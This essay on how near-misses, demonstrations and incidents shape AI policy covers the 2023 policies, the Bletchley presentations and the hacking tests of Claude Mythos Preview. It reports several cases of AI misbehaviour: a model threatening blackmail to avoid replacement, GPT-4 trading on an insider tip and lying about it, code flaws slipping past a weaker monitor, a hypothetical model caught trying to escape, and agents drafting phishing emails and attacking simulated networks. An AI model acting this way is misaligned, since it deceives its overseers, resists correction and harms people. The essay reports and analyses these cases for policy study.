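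Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin later found, in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), that the effect depends on how people interpret the escape. Their experiments used stories about a household facing a hurricane, a cruise in hurricane season and an oil rig in the path of a storm. Participants who saw the near-miss as a disaster that did not occur took more risks afterwards, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more inclined to protect themselves. In *Close encounters*, Dillon calls these "resilient" and "vulnerable" near-misses, because the same escape can make a system look robust or fragile.

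Small changes in wording can produce either reading. A report that a storm passed over a house without damage is reassuring, but adding that it flattened the garage next door reminds the reader what could have happened. Dillon thinks mentioning the damage next door works through memory. It changes how dangerous the next storm feels but barely changes people's estimate of how likely it is.

Optimism seems to be part of the explanation. In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, Dillon and Tinsley (2015) found that participants who read about a harmless near-miss became more optimistic in general and took less protective action, though their appetite for risk stayed the same. Dillon and Tinsley also tested warnings designed to offset the effect. A government would struggle to correct for a general change of mood, because optimistic officials don't usually think of optimism as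 a reason for their decisions.

Tinsley and colleagues define a near-miss more narrowly than the definition used for the earlier cases. They count only good outcomes that depended on chance and exclude crises averted by last-minute efforts. When a security team stops a misbehaving AI system, it can fairly claim that its precautions worked. Reassurance is therefore more tempting than after a lucky escape, and sometimes more justified.

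### From hypothetical storms to governments

Participants in these experiments make hypothetical decisions about hypothetical hazards, and real near-misses have had more mixed effects. In 1996 many South Carolinians evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. Dillon describes a study in which Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter looked for a "cry wolf" effect when Hurricane Fran approached later that year. They did not find one, and the unnecessary evacuations played only a minor part in people's decisions about Fran.

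*Risk perceptions and mitigation behaviors of residents following a near-miss wildfire* draws on surveys of residents before and after a wildfire that spared their community. Residents thought the risk was significantly lower after the fire, yet more of them intended to take each of nine protective measures. They may have felt that the worst was over but also noticed, for the first time, hazards such as dry brush beside the house. Some of them probably never took the measures they intended to.

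NASA, which also supplied some of the participants for the spacecraft experiment, provides better evidence about organisations. Foam debris had struck the space shuttle on at least seven launches before it fatally damaged *Columbia* during a launch in 2003, and each time luck prevented a disaster. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* reports research by Madsen, which found that NASA recorded its near-misses better, and used them more, when its leaders backed up their talk of safety and stressed how much a project mattered. *Columbia* flew at a time when staff reported few near-misses. Tinsley argues that near-misses come before most man-made disasters and that organisations often fail to learn from them.

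Legislators differ from shuttle managers because other people compete to interpret events for them. NASA's mistaken press release about the asteroid Asclepius was a clear example of the "almost happened" interpretation, and the Joint Chiefs' staff interpreted Solar Sunrise in a similarly alarming way. Policy entrepreneurs have a strong reason to supply alarming interpretations, so a government may be less complacent about near-misses than a homeowner is. But the policy's opponents, who may have more money, can supply reassuring ones.

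The experiments also don't test how groups make decisions. Dillon identifies this as the obvious next subject, and asks which interpretation would prevail if experience had reassured some members of a group and alarmed others. The rover result therefore can't be assumed to hold in a cabinet meeting. But it is probably still true there that an event doesn't determine how people interpret it, and that a harmless one will reassure many people unless somebody explains how close it came to disaster.

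### Randomised studies of messages about AI

An ideal experiment would randomly assign legislators or their staff to watch an AI system break into a computer, read a report of a real incident, or do neither. The researchers would then ask all of them how they see the risks and which policies they support, and ask again some months later.

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Kaylyn Jackson Schiff and Daniel Schiff, 2023) tested whether stories and expert information about AI engage policymakers. Working with an AI think tank, the researchers emailed more than 7,300 American state legislators. Some emails told a story about AI, some offered expert information, and a control group received more ordinary material about the organisation. The researchers then tracked whether the legislators followed links or signed up for an event. Stories and expert information each raised engagement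 by roughly 30 per cent, which suggests that describing a vivid incident may help get legislators' attention. However, clicking on a link takes little commitment, and a legislator may be curious about AI without wanting to regulate it.

In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms*, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) report three experiments with 10,800 participants, who saw headlines that presented AI as a threat to humanity, as a source of present harms such as bias, or as beneficial. The headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about present harms. Participants worried more about present harms than about catastrophe whichever headlines they saw. A warning can therefore add a worry without displacing others, though a legislature with limited time still has to choose which to address.

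Neither study showed anyone a demonstration or an incident report, so neither can determine whether seeing a demonstration is more persuasive than reading a report. A follow-up experiment based on the near-miss research could describe the same incident to one group as an attack that monitoring had stopped, and to another as an attack that had got past every safeguard except the last. If the reactions differed as much as they did with the Mars rover, the company that wrote the incident report would strongly influence the response through its wording.

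### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that people would never get a clear signal to start preparing for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of AI that surpasses human abilities.

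He began with an experiment, published in 1968, in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room through a vent while students filled in a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75 per cent reported the smoke. Only 10 per cent did when they sat with two actors who ignored it. Among groups of three ordinary students, somebody reported it in only 38 per cent. If each student had been as likely to report it as a student alone, the figure would have been about 98 per cent (1 − 0.25³).

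Yudkowsky concluded that a fire alarm is useful mainly for social reasons. Smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire, because most alarms are false. But when an alarm rings, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so people can leave without looking foolish. He thought AI would produce many warning signs but no equivalent of the alarm. People could dispute what each advance meant, and those who took it seriously would still risk embarrassment.

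He expected this because inventions often look distant until shortly before they arrive, even to their inventors. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and the brothers flew two years later. AI researchers judge how far off AGI is partly by how hard the work feels with present tools, and it may keep feeling hard until better tools appear. Yudkowsky also described asking a conference panel to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. The panellists had been sure that AGI was decades away, but they hesitated and gave only tentative answers.

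The smoke experiment doesn't fully support the claim about embarrassment. When Latané and Darley interviewed the students who had stayed put, most said they had decided the smoke was something harmless, such as steam or air-conditioning vapour. They had seen that their companions were calm and misread the situation. Better evidence might correct that mistake, which is different from knowing there is a fire and being too embarrassed to say so. Katja Grace, an AI researcher, similarly argued in *Beyond Fire Alarms* (2021) that fear of embarrassment explains less than Yudkowsky supposed.

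Governments have also acted on ambiguous evidence of danger. President Ford's show of hands on swine flu worked much like a fire alarm, because everybody in the room could see that everybody else agreed, even though most of CDC's advisers privately thought a pandemic unlikely. The social pressure that keeps people in a smoky room can therefore also make them respond to a false alarm. Yudkowsky's claim about AI could still hold despite this example, because flu experts belonged to an established profession with a shared theory of pandemics, and AI researchers had nothing comparable for AGI.

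His claim was about a shared recognition that AGI is close and that it is time to act. He did not predict that governments would ignore AI, so laws on deepfakes or biased hiring software are not evidence against him. Neither is a summit where ministers express concern but leave with different ideas of what they are concerned about.

### Whether a warning shot would change behaviour

Nate Soares, who led the same institute, applied this kind of pessimism to incidents in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change the Picture Much* (2022). He compared AI incidents with COVID-19, which killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars. Soares expected a sensible world to respond to the pandemic by banning gain-of-function research, which modifies viruses to make them more dangerous or transmissible. The work is often publicly funded, and few people profit from it. If governments could not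 stop it after such a disaster, he argued, a smaller AI incident would hardly lead them to restrain an industry with enormous commercial value.

The record partly supports Soares, since Congress did not aim its early COVID-19 laws at preventing another pandemic. But in 2014 the American government had paused funding for some gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS after several laboratory mistakes. CDC staff had risked exposure to live anthrax, and forgotten vials of smallpox had turned up in a government laboratory in Maryland. Nobody fell ill, but these near-misses led to the restriction that Soares thought a pandemic should have produced. The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with a review process. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another halt to federal funding for the most dangerous work. By then many Republicans believed that such research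 had caused the pandemic, and so they had someone to blame for it.

These examples weaken the claim that warning shots change nothing. They weaken his comparison with AI less, because the government funded the virus research and could stop funding it, whereas private companies fund most AI development.

Buck Shlegeris, the head of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, doubted that the companies themselves would stop. In *Would Catching Your AIs Trying to Escape Convince AI Developers to Slow Down or Undeploy?* (2024), he imagined a company whose AI systems do most of its research and whose monitors catch one of them trying to escape. Some staff call this proof that the system is working against them. Others reply that it was probably imitating science fiction or that a quirk of training was the cause, and that AI systems have been doing strange things for years. Shutting the system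 down would be very expensive and would let less careful competitors get ahead. The company could instead train the system not to repeat the behaviour, but that might only make it harder to catch.

Shlegeris presented this as a thought experiment, and it suits his organisation, which develops ways of using AI systems safely even if they can't be trusted. It still identifies a weakness in the idea of a warning shot, because one incident rarely shows why a system misbehaved, and the people best placed to investigate have the most to lose from an alarming answer.

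A small test of Shlegeris's prediction came in May 2025, when Anthropic published the results of safety tests on its model Claude Opus 4. In one fictional scenario, the model learned that it was about to be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair in 84 per cent of the runs in which its replacement was said to share its values. Anthropic released the model the same day. Critics objected, much as Shlegeris's imaginary staff would have, that the testers had designed the scenario to leave the model few other options. They had a point, because blackmail in a fictional scenario is weak evidence of what a model would do in a real situation. The episode is therefore consistent with his prediction but is not a strong test of it.

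### The case for demonstrations and incidents

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), by its chief executive Sam Altman, defended releasing increasingly powerful systems one after another. This would let the public and policymakers experience the benefits and drawbacks for themselves, the essay argued, and give them time to adapt and put regulation in place. On this view, every release is a capability demonstration. Although the argument also justifies selling the product, it has some support from Eligible Receiver, where officials took the danger seriously after seeing it on their own networks. However, people who use a product that works well may mostly learn that it is useful.

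In *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2023) proposed deliberately training AI models to have dangerous traits, such as deceiving their developers. Researchers could then study those traits, much as biologists breed mice with a disease in order to study it. One benefit they listed was concrete evidence of the risk that others could examine. A model trained to deceive can prove that deception is possible and hard to remove, but not that ordinary training produces it, which sceptics will ask about first.

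Others expect little to happen until people get hurt. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, recounted in 2025 that the head of a leading AI company had told him governments might not regulate AI until there was a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. The executive had reportedly talked to governments and given up hope of persuading them. This is hearsay about an unnamed person with an interest in the outcome, but it is consistent with Birkland's finding that visible damage drives policy. Such a disaster would also do far more harm than the term "warning shot" implies.

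### What each view predicts

These positions are easier to compare once we specify what would count against each one. None of the people named below proposed these tests, which are inferences from their arguments.

| View | What it predicts for AI | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Near-miss experiments (Dillon and Tinsley) | A harmless incident reassures many people unless reports stress how close it came to disaster | Alarm rises by the same amount however companies describe the incident |
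| No fire alarm (Yudkowsky) | Experts keep disputing what each advance means, and concern stays embarrassing for many of them | One event after which researchers, companies and governments openly agree that action is due |
| Warning shots change little (Soares) | Governments respond with studies, meetings or badly aimed rules, and development continues | A binding limit on the most advanced systems, adopted because of an incident |
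| Caught models stay in use (Shlegeris) | A company corrects the behaviour and carries on, citing its competitors | A company withdraws a valuable system for a long time because it can't explain what the system did |
| Release informs policy (Altman) | Regulation grows as officials gain experience of using AI | Officials use AI every day and lose interest in regulating it |
| Evidence persuades (Hubinger and colleagues) | Careful demonstrations of bad behaviour move sceptical experts, and policy follows | Experts accept the results and governments do nothing |
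| Only disasters work (Russell's account of an executive) | Little binding law before serious harm | Strict law after a demonstration or a harmless incident |

The assessment in every row depends on when it is made. In 2022, Soares could have counted the absence of a federal halt to gain-of-function research as support for his argument, but he had less reason to in 2025. NASA's asteroid programme also looked like a failure a year after the comet struck Jupiter, when annual spending had hardly changed.

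## ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the AI policies of 2023

By December 2023, governments seemed willing to act on AI before a disaster. OpenAI had released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and a more capable model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. Later in 2023, President Biden signed a long executive order on AI, 28 governments endorsed a declaration on its risks at Bletchley Park in England, and Britain and the United States announced public institutes to test AI models. European Union negotiators also agreed to regulate general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, under the AI Act. But President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and the next month his vice president told a summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety.

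### A demonstration open to everyone

The model behind ChatGPT was a modest improvement on models that programmers had been able to use since 2020, but ChatGPT let anyone with a web browser type a question and get a fluent answer for free. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study of the public discussion of ChatGPT, treats the launch as a focusing event, staged so that the audience could take part. It attributes some of the effect to Microsoft building the technology into its widely used products. Officials and the public learned of ChatGPT at the same time, as Birkland's definition of a focusing event requires.

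ChatGPT's launch did little harm. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about a month after a fault exposed some users' chat titles and payment details.

Eight days after GPT-4 appeared, the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful for at least six months. None of the leading companies did. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a single sentence calling the risk of extinction from AI a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most eminent researchers. The center said it wanted to create common knowledge that many experts were worried, which Yudkowsky thought no event in AI would do. But the signatories had agreed only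 that the risk was a priority, and the three companies went on training larger models.

Congress had its own demonstration on 16 May, when Senator Richard Blumenthal opened a hearing with a recording of software imitating his voice and reading words written by ChatGPT. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then told the senators that a new agency should license the most powerful models. Licensing would also have made it harder for smaller competitors to catch up with OpenAI. Later that year senators held nine closed forums on AI, which led to a policy roadmap in May 2024 but no law on the most advanced models.

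Politicians did not respond everywhere. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) analysed opinion articles in leading Swedish newspapers from the early 2010s onwards. Its preliminary finding was that academics led the debate and politicians were relatively silent. Swedish politicians may have seen less need to speak because the main rules would come from the EU. Newspaper articles are also only a partial record of what politicians do.

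### What Biden and his staff saw

Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, gave the clearest testimony that demonstrations influenced American policy. *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) quotes him as saying that the president was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone". Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had heard software that could invent a whole conversation from three seconds of a person's voice. According to Boak and O'Brien, the possibility of such fakes led him to prioritise labelling AI-generated content. The resulting provision only told the Commerce Department to issue guidance on labels and watermarks.

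Reed also said that Biden had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine. Similarly, Reagan had once asked about hackers after watching *WarGames*. According to Reed, the *Mission: Impossible* film added to an existing worry. Biden already believed that the government had acted too late on social media, and that belief probably mattered more than any film.

Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, gave White House officials a more alarming briefing. He brought a dozen test tubes in a small black box, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024). The tubes held ingredients that could have caused a pandemic if assembled correctly, and a chatbot had given him the recipe. The demonstration showed that a specialist could get the recipe and the ingredients, but not that a novice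 could do the assembly, which is the hard part.

Casagrande's company, Gryphon Scientific, had a commercial interest in the subject. Casagrande (2023), in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande*, told senators that the company had worked with AI developers since February 2023 to test their models for biological risks. *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, identifies provisions on biological weapons in the sections of Biden's order on testing, reporting and federal data, as well as rules for companies that make DNA to order. The briefing may have contributed to these provisions, but biosecurity specialists had wanted stricter screening of DNA orders for years.

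### The Bletchley demonstrations

British officials staged the most elaborate demonstrations, at the AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023. A government team called the Frontier AI Taskforce, which was about to become the AI Safety Institute, opened each roundtable on the first day with a presentation. The AI Safety Institute (2024) later described several of them:

- METR, a research organisation, told an AI agent to steal a volunteer student's login details. The agent researched him and drafted a convincing email, but could not complete the steps for setting up an account to send it from.
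- Apollo Research had GPT-4 manage a fictional company's shares and gave it an illegal tip about a merger. It traded on the tip 70 per cent of the time, and often lied to its manager about having known.
- Redwood Research had a weaker model check a stronger model's code for deliberate flaws. The weaker model missed them about half the time.
- The institute's own researchers asked a model for career advice for a teenager who liked French and history. It suggested diplomacy 93 per cent of the time if the parents were affluent and 13 per cent if they were less so.

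The institute also reported that language models' scores on 101 microbiology questions had risen from about 5 per cent to 60 per cent between 2021 and 2023.

The institute acknowledged that none of this was strong evidence of danger. It said the purpose was to show a broad audience the state of the field, "not to present robust evaluations research." It also warned that Apollo's scenario was a single example that did not show how often a model would behave that way in real use.

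The officials involved thought the demonstrations had worked. Emran Mian, a senior civil servant, told MPs that the taskforce's findings, many of them not peer reviewed, had "animated" the discussions, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). Scully (2023), a junior minister, told Parliament that attendees, "informed by demonstrations", had learned how urgent the main risks were. Ian Hogarth, the investor who chaired the taskforce, wrote in *AI Safety Institute* (2024), a progress report, that the effort to ground the summit in evidence had led nine companies to agree to let governments test their next models and had led the government to turn the taskforce into a permanent institute.

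His account does not fit the dates if he meant the presentations themselves. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, announced the institute in a speech on 26 October, six days before anybody at Bletchley saw a demonstration. Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative in preparing the summit, told the same MPs that the testing agreement continued work begun in the summer, when three leading companies had already promised access to their models. The governments published their declaration on the first day, so diplomats must have settled most of the text beforehand. The taskforce's work may have persuaded British ministers in private, months earlier. The presentations at Bletchley came too late to do more than reassure foreign delegates about decisions others had already made.

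The summit's date probably had more influence than anything shown on screen there. It gave companies a deadline, and seven published safety policies in time. *On the UK Summit*, a commentary written soon afterwards, called this an excellent result. Clifford admitted that in the summer the organisers would have been content just to put AI safety on the international agenda.

They obtained more than that, but little of it was binding. Clifford told MPs that the declaration created no formal obligations and that the companies could in theory "renege and walk away" from the testing agreement. That agreement included Britain, the United States, the EU and eight other governments (UK government, 2023). China had signed the declaration but was not invited to the session on testing. The institute received £100 million for its first years and a promise of similar funding until the end of the decade,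 but ministers declined to introduce an AI bill.

### Older proposals and new ones

Governments moved quickly partly because officials already had many of the pieces when the policy window opened.

| Policy of 2023 | What existed before ChatGPT | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| US reporting rule | The Defense Production Act of 1950 | Developers of the largest models had to share the results of safety tests |
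| US testing standards | A framework for managing AI risks, which Congress had ordered in 2021 | Standards for testing powerful models before release |
| US screening of DNA orders | Voluntary guidance from 2010 | Screening as a condition of federal research funding |
| UK and US institutes | Researchers' proposals for governments to measure what AI systems can do | Government staff with early access to companies' models |
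| EU rules for general-purpose models | Member states' drafts from late 2021 | Direct duties on developers, with stricter ones for the largest models |

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published the proposal for government measurement with the researcher Jess Whittlestone in 2021. In July 2023 he set out how the British taskforce might test models. Clark was a policy entrepreneur in Kingdon's sense, and his company stood to benefit if governments adopted the kind of tests it already ran on its own models.

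ChatGPT had its clearest effect on the EU's AI Act. The European Commission had proposed the Act in April 2021 as a law about uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants or assessing credit, and it hardly dealt with models that were not built for a particular use. Member states had begun to discuss such models before ChatGPT but put off deciding what to require of their developers. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to impose duties directly on those developers. France, Germany and Italy resisted that autumn, partly to protect young European companies. As late as 8 November, Clifford told MPs that the EU was still debating how, "if at all", to regulate the most powerful models. Negotiators reached agreement on the Act a month later.

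Both the American order and the European law used the amount of computation in a model's training to decide which models were dangerous enough for the strictest rules. The American threshold was 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and the European one was 10²⁵. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵, above the European threshold but below the American one, which no model then on the market reached. Such a threshold is easy to check before a model exists, but it only roughly predicts what the model will be able to do.

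### The American reversal

California came closest to turning the concerns of 2023 into binding American law. SB 1047, a bill by the state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down, and the state could have sued them over mass casualties or very costly damage. OpenAI opposed the bill and said such rules should be federal, although Altman had asked senators for a licensing agency the year before. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 because it covered models based on their cost and size, without considering whether people used them in risky settings.

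President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as the Republican platform had promised the previous summer. Agencies had already finished many of the tasks in the order, but the regulation that would have made developers report regularly was still a draft. Presidents can issue executive orders, and revoke those of their predecessors, without Congress.

The order's rule tying federal research money to DNA screening partially survived, though it was weaker in practice than on paper. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* notes that an order of May 2025, which also halted funding for the riskiest virus research, renewed the rule. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for enforcing it. But The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that the administration had been slow to replace Biden's directives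 and that, at times, nobody in the White House had worked solely on biosecurity.

The tone abroad changed in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Clifford had told MPs that the hosts of the next two meetings had accepted them as AI safety summits, but France renamed its meeting the AI Action Summit, and President Macron used it to promote €109 billion of investment in AI. JD Vance, the American vice president, warned Europeans against excessive regulation. The United States and Britain both declined to sign the final declaration, though for different reasons. The British government complained that the declaration said too little about national security.

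Three days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and told it not to focus on bias or freedom of speech. Fifteen months earlier, Clifford had cited the demonstration of biased career advice as evidence that the Bletchley summit took such harms seriously. In June 2025 the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its new remit covered voluntary agreements with companies and the security risks of AI, including foreign systems.

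### DeepSeek and the Sputnik comparison

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that worked through a problem step by step before answering. It performed about as well as o1, OpenAI's best publicly available reasoning model, and anyone could download it for free. DeepSeek had reported spending only about $5.6 million on the final training run of the model R1 was built on, a figure that excluded earlier research and the cost of buying chips. On 27 January Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI companies use, lost almost $600 billion of its market value. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", and many politicians and journalists repeated the phrase.

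The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. It harmed nobody, but it showed that Soviet rockets were powerful enough to reach the United States. President Eisenhower was less worried than the public, because secret reconnaissance flights had given him a better idea of how few missiles the Soviets had. Lyndon Johnson, then the Senate majority leader, held hearings on the supposed lag, and the first American attempt to launch a satellite blew up on live television in December. In 1958 the government set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency, which still funds military research. That year Congress also created NASA and passed the National Defense Education Act, which put about a billion dollars into student loans, science teaching and languages. Supporters of federal aid to education had failed for years to pass a bill, and succeeded once they could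 present it as defence. Sputnik led to lasting institutions, but nearly all of them were meant to help the United States catch up, and the Americans built missiles faster.

DeepSeek had a similar effect on the debate over AI. In March 2025 OpenAI cited Chinese competition when it asked the White House to protect AI companies from state laws, and that July's AI Action Plan was titled "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan". Supporters and critics of the export controls that the United States had placed on advanced chips in 2022 could both use DeepSeek's R1 model to support the policy they already favoured. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought R1 made the controls more important, while critics thought the controls had taught Chinese engineers to do more with less computing power.

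Italy blocked DeepSeek's app, and Australia and Taiwan banned it from official devices. These governments were worried about data going to China, not about what a more capable model might do. R1 also exposed a weakness in the compute thresholds of 2023, because its base model had apparently been trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations.

The American election did much more than DeepSeek to cause the reversal, which began before most people had heard of R1. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 four months before R1 came out, Britain published a plan for rapid growth in AI the week before, and Trump revoked Biden's order on the day of the release. DeepSeek gave people who already wanted fewer rules a vivid reason to offer in public.

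ChatGPT persuaded governments to hold summits, but it also persuaded companies to speed up. In February 2023 Google announced a rival chatbot, which it opened to users that March, while Microsoft put OpenAI's technology into its search engine. Governments could be somewhat cautious in 2023 because the leading companies were American and seemed well ahead of everyone else. When a rival demonstrates exactly the same capability, caution looks like a way of losing.

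### What remained by late 2026

The British institute, now called AISI, kept its staff and its access to companies' models. In 2026 it evaluated the hacking skills of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and reported on whether AI systems were becoming harder to oversee. Other countries had copied it, and by late 2024 AISI counted ten such bodies in an international network. AISI still lacked legal powers. *Safety first?*, by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, had argued that voluntary access could not provide proper assurance and that Parliament should legislate. Testing that depends on companies' consent can warn a government early, but the government may have no way to act on the warning.

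US states had gone further than Congress. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) reports that the number of state AI laws grew from one in 2016 to 131 in 2024, many of them on narrower subjects such as deepfakes. A year to the day after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed a weaker law, SB 53, which makes the largest developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. In December 2025 BioWorld reported an executive order intended to override state AI laws, which Congress had failed to do. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so Trump's relied on lawsuits and pressure over federal funding. By November 2026 Congress had still not acted, but Colorado had replaced its broad AI law that May.

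The EU's rules lasted best. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document their models and summarise their training data. Those with the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained powers to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

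In July 2026 the EU postponed the older part of the Act, the rules for high-risk uses that the Commission had proposed before ChatGPT existed, to December 2027 and August 2028. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow national authorities. The rules that ChatGPT had prompted needed neither the standards nor the national authorities, because a single office in Brussels enforces them against a small number of companies.

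That office began using its powers within a month. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some covered security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data. If the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate a model itself, whereas the British institute needs the company's agreement.

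## Claude Mythos Preview and the response to it

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but declined to sell it to the public. AISI tested the model with Anthropic's agreement. Anthropic claimed that the model could find unknown flaws in software and write working attacks on them, and that it had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, quoted Anthropic's explanation that it held the model back because AI was advancing so fast that people less committed to safety would soon have the same capabilities, and the software industry needed time to prepare.

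Unlike ChatGPT, which anyone could try in 2022, Mythos Preview was available to almost nobody, so governments had to judge it from the reports of people who had used it. Anthropic's own report was 244 pages long and, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, was the first such document the company had published for a model it was not selling.

### What a simulated attack measures

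The AI Security Institute (AISI) has run hacking tests on AI models since 2023, so it could compare Mythos Preview with earlier systems. Its simpler tests are "capture the flag" puzzles, in which a model must exploit a weakness to retrieve hidden text. No model could solve the expert-level puzzles before April 2025. Mythos Preview solved them 73 per cent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

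A real attack requires many such steps in a row. AISI therefore built a cyber range called "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with deliberate weaknesses. An attacker needs 32 steps to get from exploring the network to controlling all of it. AISI estimates this would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6.

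The rise from 16 steps to 22 is less dramatic than the rise from no completed attacks to three. If, as a simplification, all 32 steps are equally hard and a single failure ends the attack, a model that succeeds at 90 per cent of steps will finish about 3 per cent of its attempts (0.9³²). At 96.3 per cent it will finish 30 per cent, and at 98.4 per cent it will finish 60 per cent. Steady improvement on individual steps can therefore look like a sudden leap in completed attacks.

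AISI later tested a newer version of the model, which finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts is a small sample, and two equally good models would differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. But the newer version also finished a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. That range simulates an attack on industrial equipment, and the first version had failed to complete it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched the first version's 3 out of 10 on "The Last Ones", according to the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

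Both ranges were easier targets than most real companies' networks. They had no staff looking for intruders and no defensive software, and the tests did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off an alarm. The researchers also gave it access to the network and told it to attack. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had been given access, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The NSA's hackers in Eligible Receiver, by contrast, had attacked working networks.

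In another respect the test probably understated the danger. AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and the results were still improving at that limit. Drew Breunig concluded from this that if a model keeps finding flaws for as long as somebody pays for it, a system's owner has to spend more on finding them than attackers will (Willison, 2026, *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*). Anthropic charged $25 per million tokens for text the model read, so a full attempt would cost at least $2,500 before discounts, which many criminal groups could afford.

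### Access through Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave the model to a group of organisations that maintain widely used software, so that they could fix it before others had similar tools. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, as well as more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to groups that secure open-source software.

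The demonstration worked for these partners much as Eligible Receiver had for John Hamre at the Pentagon. They saw flaws in their own systems and could order the repairs. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, claimed that Mythos Preview and similar models had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered the model as good as elite researchers, though it found no new kinds of flaw. Both companies had early access to a valuable product, which gave them some reason to judge it generously.

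Like the utility executives who watched the Aurora video, most of the world's banks, hospitals and power companies had evidence that other people's software was vulnerable but no way to test their own.

### The charge of exaggeration

Sceptics doubted that Mythos Preview was much better than its rivals. They pointed out that GPT-5.5 scored about as well on many hacking tests and had been released without catastrophe. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, examined the claim by separating two skills. An attacker has to find a flaw and then develop an exploit, a way of using the flaw to make a program misbehave.

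Epoch AI combined about fifteen sets of tests, most of which measure exploit development, into an index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 per cent confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The sceptics had partly misread the scores, because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one Anthropic gave to its partners. Several of the tests were also too easy to show a difference between the two models.

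In February, AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both beat that forecast, but AISI could not tell whether this was an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. It had only six tasks that take people eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

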